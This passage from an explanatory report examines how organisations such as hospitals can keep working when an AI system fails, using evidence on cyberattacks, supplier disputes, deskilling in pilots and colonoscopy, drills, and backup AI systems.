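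An earlier manuscript, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, there were about 8 additional deaths per 1,000 compared with other hospitals in the same state, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance, and about 12 compared with hospitals that were attacked later. The rise was larger in the 31 attacks that visibly disrupted care, at 13 to 19 per 1,000. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, a sign of how many scans hospitals could not do.

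The manuscript found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died may have been likely to die within weeks anyway, or a small rise may be hard to detect among a larger number of deaths. The harm is therefore less certain than the headline percentage suggests.

These attacks also disabled far more than AI. A hospital that lost only its AI would still have its records, scanners and drug pumps, so it should do much better. But hospitals have known for decades that computers fail, and most keep written procedures for working on paper. If patients still die because staff have to use those procedures, a fallback for AI that exists only as a document is unlikely to work well.

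McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat, with no detectable rise in deaths. But during a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). The region coped because the neighbours' own systems still worked. If a shared AI failed at every hospital in the region at once, no neighbour could take the extra patients.

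A hospital left to itself will probably spend too little on a fallback, because others share the benefit. If patients and other hospitals would otherwise bear 15 million of the 25 million euros in losses that the fallback prevents, it is worth only 1 million euros a year to the hospital that pays for it, compared with 2.5 million to everyone together.

### When the supplier goes, or changes its terms

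An organisation can lose access to an AI system that still works. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

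The dispute was about who may control a model, not how accurate it is, so a defence contractor that had built its work around Claude could not have avoided the problem by testing the model more carefully. Nor could it have known from one month to the next how the courts would rule.

Removing a model can take a long time. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warned that taking such models out later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they have a reason to stress how hard removal would be. Companies can download the models and run them on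 their own computers, so no supplier can switch them off, but a new law could force companies to stop using them. Most of the companies would then switch to another model, so the case supports keeping the ability to change suppliers more than the ability to work without AI.

A fallback also makes it easier for an organisation to refuse a supplier's demands, even if the AI never fails. Suppose leaving a supplier would cost a hospital 30 million euros. If the supplier demands an extra 10 million, the hospital will pay. If a fallback cut the cost of leaving to 5 million, the hospital would refuse, and a supplier that knew this might not ask. A fallback also helps the hospital refuse terms that aren't about money, such as permission to train on patients' records or a requirement to install every update at once. A regulator, too, will hesitate to order a faulty system off if the hospital would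 have to close without it.

Competition provides much of this freedom more cheaply. If five companies sell a suitable AI, a hospital can refuse one company's terms and buy from another. It needs a fallback only to refuse a condition that all five impose or to escape a fault they share. The freedom a fallback adds is therefore worth little for letter-drafting software, which many companies sell, and much more for a specialised product with one or two makers.

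### People who only watch lose practice

A fallback that depends on people can decay without anyone noticing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks that couldn't be automated and the job of taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who only watches the plant loses the skill of running it. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than ordinary running required. She also needs time to work out the plant's state, which she would already know if she had been running it.

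Bainbridge noticed that the first years of automation are misleading because the people watching the machines have spent years doing the work by hand, and their successors won't have. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Airline pilots are the classic test case because autopilots have flown most of each flight for decades. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled an aircraft they could still have flown, and all 228 people on board died. One accident can't show how common the problem is, so researchers have tested pilots in simulators.

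Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

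Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that hand-flying skills fade too. They had 126 pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

A hospital or bank therefore has to check when its staff last did the task unaided, because experience alone doesn't make them a reliable fallback. The first study also suggests that practising routine cases isn't enough, since the pilots struggled most to work out what had gone wrong.

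### What happened to colonoscopy without AI

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. A doctor's skill is often measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that had the AI on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

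| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or 60 fewer patients per 1,000, and the data are consistent with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Romańczyk was surprised and suspects that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame, according to Rogelberg (2025).

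The last row of the table shows that doctors in Poland had a slightly lower rate with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is surprising because a review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI worsened the doctors' unaided work. If so, some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with unaided work by doctors who were already used to AI.

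But both rates may have fallen because the doctors were busier. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The patients also differed, but adjusting for their age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

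The decline was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's decline could easily be chance. The centres that started with the highest rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have missed mostly growths that are less likely to become cancer.

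In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against blaming AI alone. In a 2026 review, Sánchez found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

Two further studies of colonoscopy found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

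| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with any result between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a moderate loss is still possible. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

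The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, compared more than 4,700 examinations over three years. According to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without AI, and the others neither improved nor declined. But the study covered a single centre, and its researchers included developers of the AI. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

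Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas their own study tested doctors after the AI was gone. The decline may therefore be a lapse of attention that disappears once people get used to working alone again. That would be reassuring for a hospital that loses its supplier and has months to adjust. It would be less reassuring in an outage, because the first day is much more like the Polish study, with doctors who had AI the day before and expect it back the next.

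None of these studies followed doctors who had used AI from their first colonoscopy. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, which is generally optimistic about AI in medicine, warns that doctors early in their careers may never acquire some skills. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises the same concern about people who learn ultrasound only with AI, though it acknowledges there is no direct evidence of skill loss in that field. A shortage of people who ever learned the skill would be much harder to fix than a lapse of attention, and would appear only as older staff retire.

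### What makes a fallback work

A fallback needs enough people, recent practice, records they can read, and someone with the authority to switch over. If it lacks any of these, it will probably fail. If each is in place 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four are in place only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, which is about the reliability of the poor fallback in the first example. If each is in place 95% of the time, all four are in place 81% of the time, and the fallback is worth about 2 million euros a year instead of 1 million.

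In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per mammogram to about 1.1. If a clinic cut its radiologists by the same proportion and the AI then failed, those who remained could read every mammogram once, but only about one in ten twice. The clinic could accept mostly single readings for a week or postpone appointments, since a short delay rarely matters in screening. For a longer outage, it would need an agreement with other clinics or with retired radiologists, who would need recent practice.

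A backlog can also last much longer than the outage. If an office receives 300 cases a day and can decide all of them with AI but only 100 without it, a five-day outage leaves 1,000 cases waiting. If the office can decide 350 a day once the AI is back, clearing the backlog takes 20 working days.

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, with simulators for what they can't safely practise on the real thing. An office could similarly give each caseworker a few cases a week to handle without AI. Some should be difficult, since a rusty caseworker is likely to go wrong on those. The office should also score the results, because people are poor judges of whether their own skills have faded.

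**Records.** A nurse can't give the right drug if the only list of a patient's drugs is in a system that is down. A hospital can keep a recent copy of the essentials, such as drugs, allergies and planned operations, on paper or on a computer that isn't connected to its network. Even when the full notes are available, they may be too long and disorderly to use quickly if staff have come to rely on AI summaries. The hospital should make sure that a doctor who has never met the patient can find the main facts in those notes within a few minutes.

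**Authority.** Somebody on every shift must be allowed to start the fallback without asking permission, and must know which work to drop. That person also needs to know who can decide to go back to the AI, because staff under pressure may want to do that too soon.

**Drills.** An organisation can only find out whether all of this works by trying it. In a drill, staff do the task without the AI while someone records how long the changeover takes, how many cases they finish and how many they get wrong. Some drills should come without warning and at night, and some should assume that the phones and records are down too. Ten drills give only a rough answer. If four succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Failed drills also show what to fix, such as an out-of-date phone list or a password that only one person knows.

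In the first example, drills that raised the fallback's reliability from 40% to 80% would add 1 million euros a year to its value.

### A second AI as the backup

A second AI from a different supplier has advantages over people as a fallback. It can handle the full volume of work at once, day or night, and it doesn't get out of practice. It is often the better choice for an outage or the loss of a supplier.

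A second AI is weakest as a fallback when the first has failed because of a fault. Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often share errors, so a hospital that stops using one model because it misreads a new kind of case may find that the other misreads it too. The two may also run on the same cloud, or depend on the same hospital network that a criminal has locked. And if a court or regulator bans AI from the task, both systems have to stop.

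Suppose two-thirds of failures are outages or lost suppliers, and the second AI works in 90% of those. The other third are faults and cyberattacks, and it works in 30% of them. The second AI then works in 70% of all failures, which makes it worth 1.75 million euros a year in the first example. Adding an AI-free fallback that works 40% of the time, independently of the second AI, is worth only another 300,000 euros a year. One that works 80% of the time adds 600,000.

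So an organisation with a good second AI gains much less from keeping people in practice and may reasonably decide to keep only a small team. But this calculation treats all failures as equally harmful. A fault that both systems share is likely to be among the worst, because it can also affect other organisations and leave nobody nearby to help. If such failures do several times the average harm, the AI-free fallback is worth correspondingly more.

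The second AI also needs testing. A system unused for a year may no longer connect to the records, or an update may have changed it. An organisation can send it a small share of everyday cases, which keeps the connection working and shows how often the two systems disagree.

### The price of practice

Practising without AI can harm patients today. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it. If a clinic that screens 50,000 women a year read 5% of their mammograms without AI, it would find three or four fewer cancers a year. The women in that 5% would definitely get worse screening in order to protect other people from an outage that may never happen, and the clinic could hardly justify that if there were a safer way to practise.

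A safer way for radiologists to get regular practice with mammograms is to read each image before they see the AI's result, as Pesapane advises. The patient loses nothing, and the clinic needs only to allow extra time. Radiologists can also practise on old cases for which the clinic knows the answer.

Colonoscopy is harder because the doctor can't look again a week later. One solution is to have a second person watch the AI's screen and speak up if the doctor misses something. The commentary on Okumura's study mentions a trial in which a second observer monitored the AI and detection still improved for some doctors. This requires an extra person, so a hospital would probably do it only for some examinations. Where this isn't possible, staff should practise in a simulator or on cases where the AI adds little.

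Another objection is that the old method could never handle today's volume. Duke's voice agent, for example, cut the share of calls that go directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. If Duke cut the number of triage nurses in proportion and the agent then failed, each nurse would face almost three times as many calls. The objection is even stronger for card payments, since people couldn't check them all in time.

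But a fallback doesn't have to do all the work. In the first example, a failure still costs 5 million euros with a fallback, partly because some work doesn't get done. The nurses could answer callers with dangerous symptoms and ask the others to ring back. The bank could return to fixed rules, which need no people, and accept more fraud and more blocked payments for a few days. The organisation has to decide in advance which cases come first, because staff deciding during an outage may take them in the order they arrive.

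Some skills aren't worth keeping. Hardly anyone wants engineers to practise with slide rules in case calculators fail. But it is easy to give up a skill too soon. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. The academy resumed the training in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or attack the satellites.

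An organisation can let a skill go if an AI outage would do little harm, or if it has a dependable alternative that needs no special skill, such as a fixed rule or a formula. It should be more cautious if its staff use the skill to check the AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that someone who can't measure an ultrasound image unaided may not recognise that the AI has measured it wrongly. Reviewers who lose such a skill miss more errors in their daily work, even if the AI never goes down.
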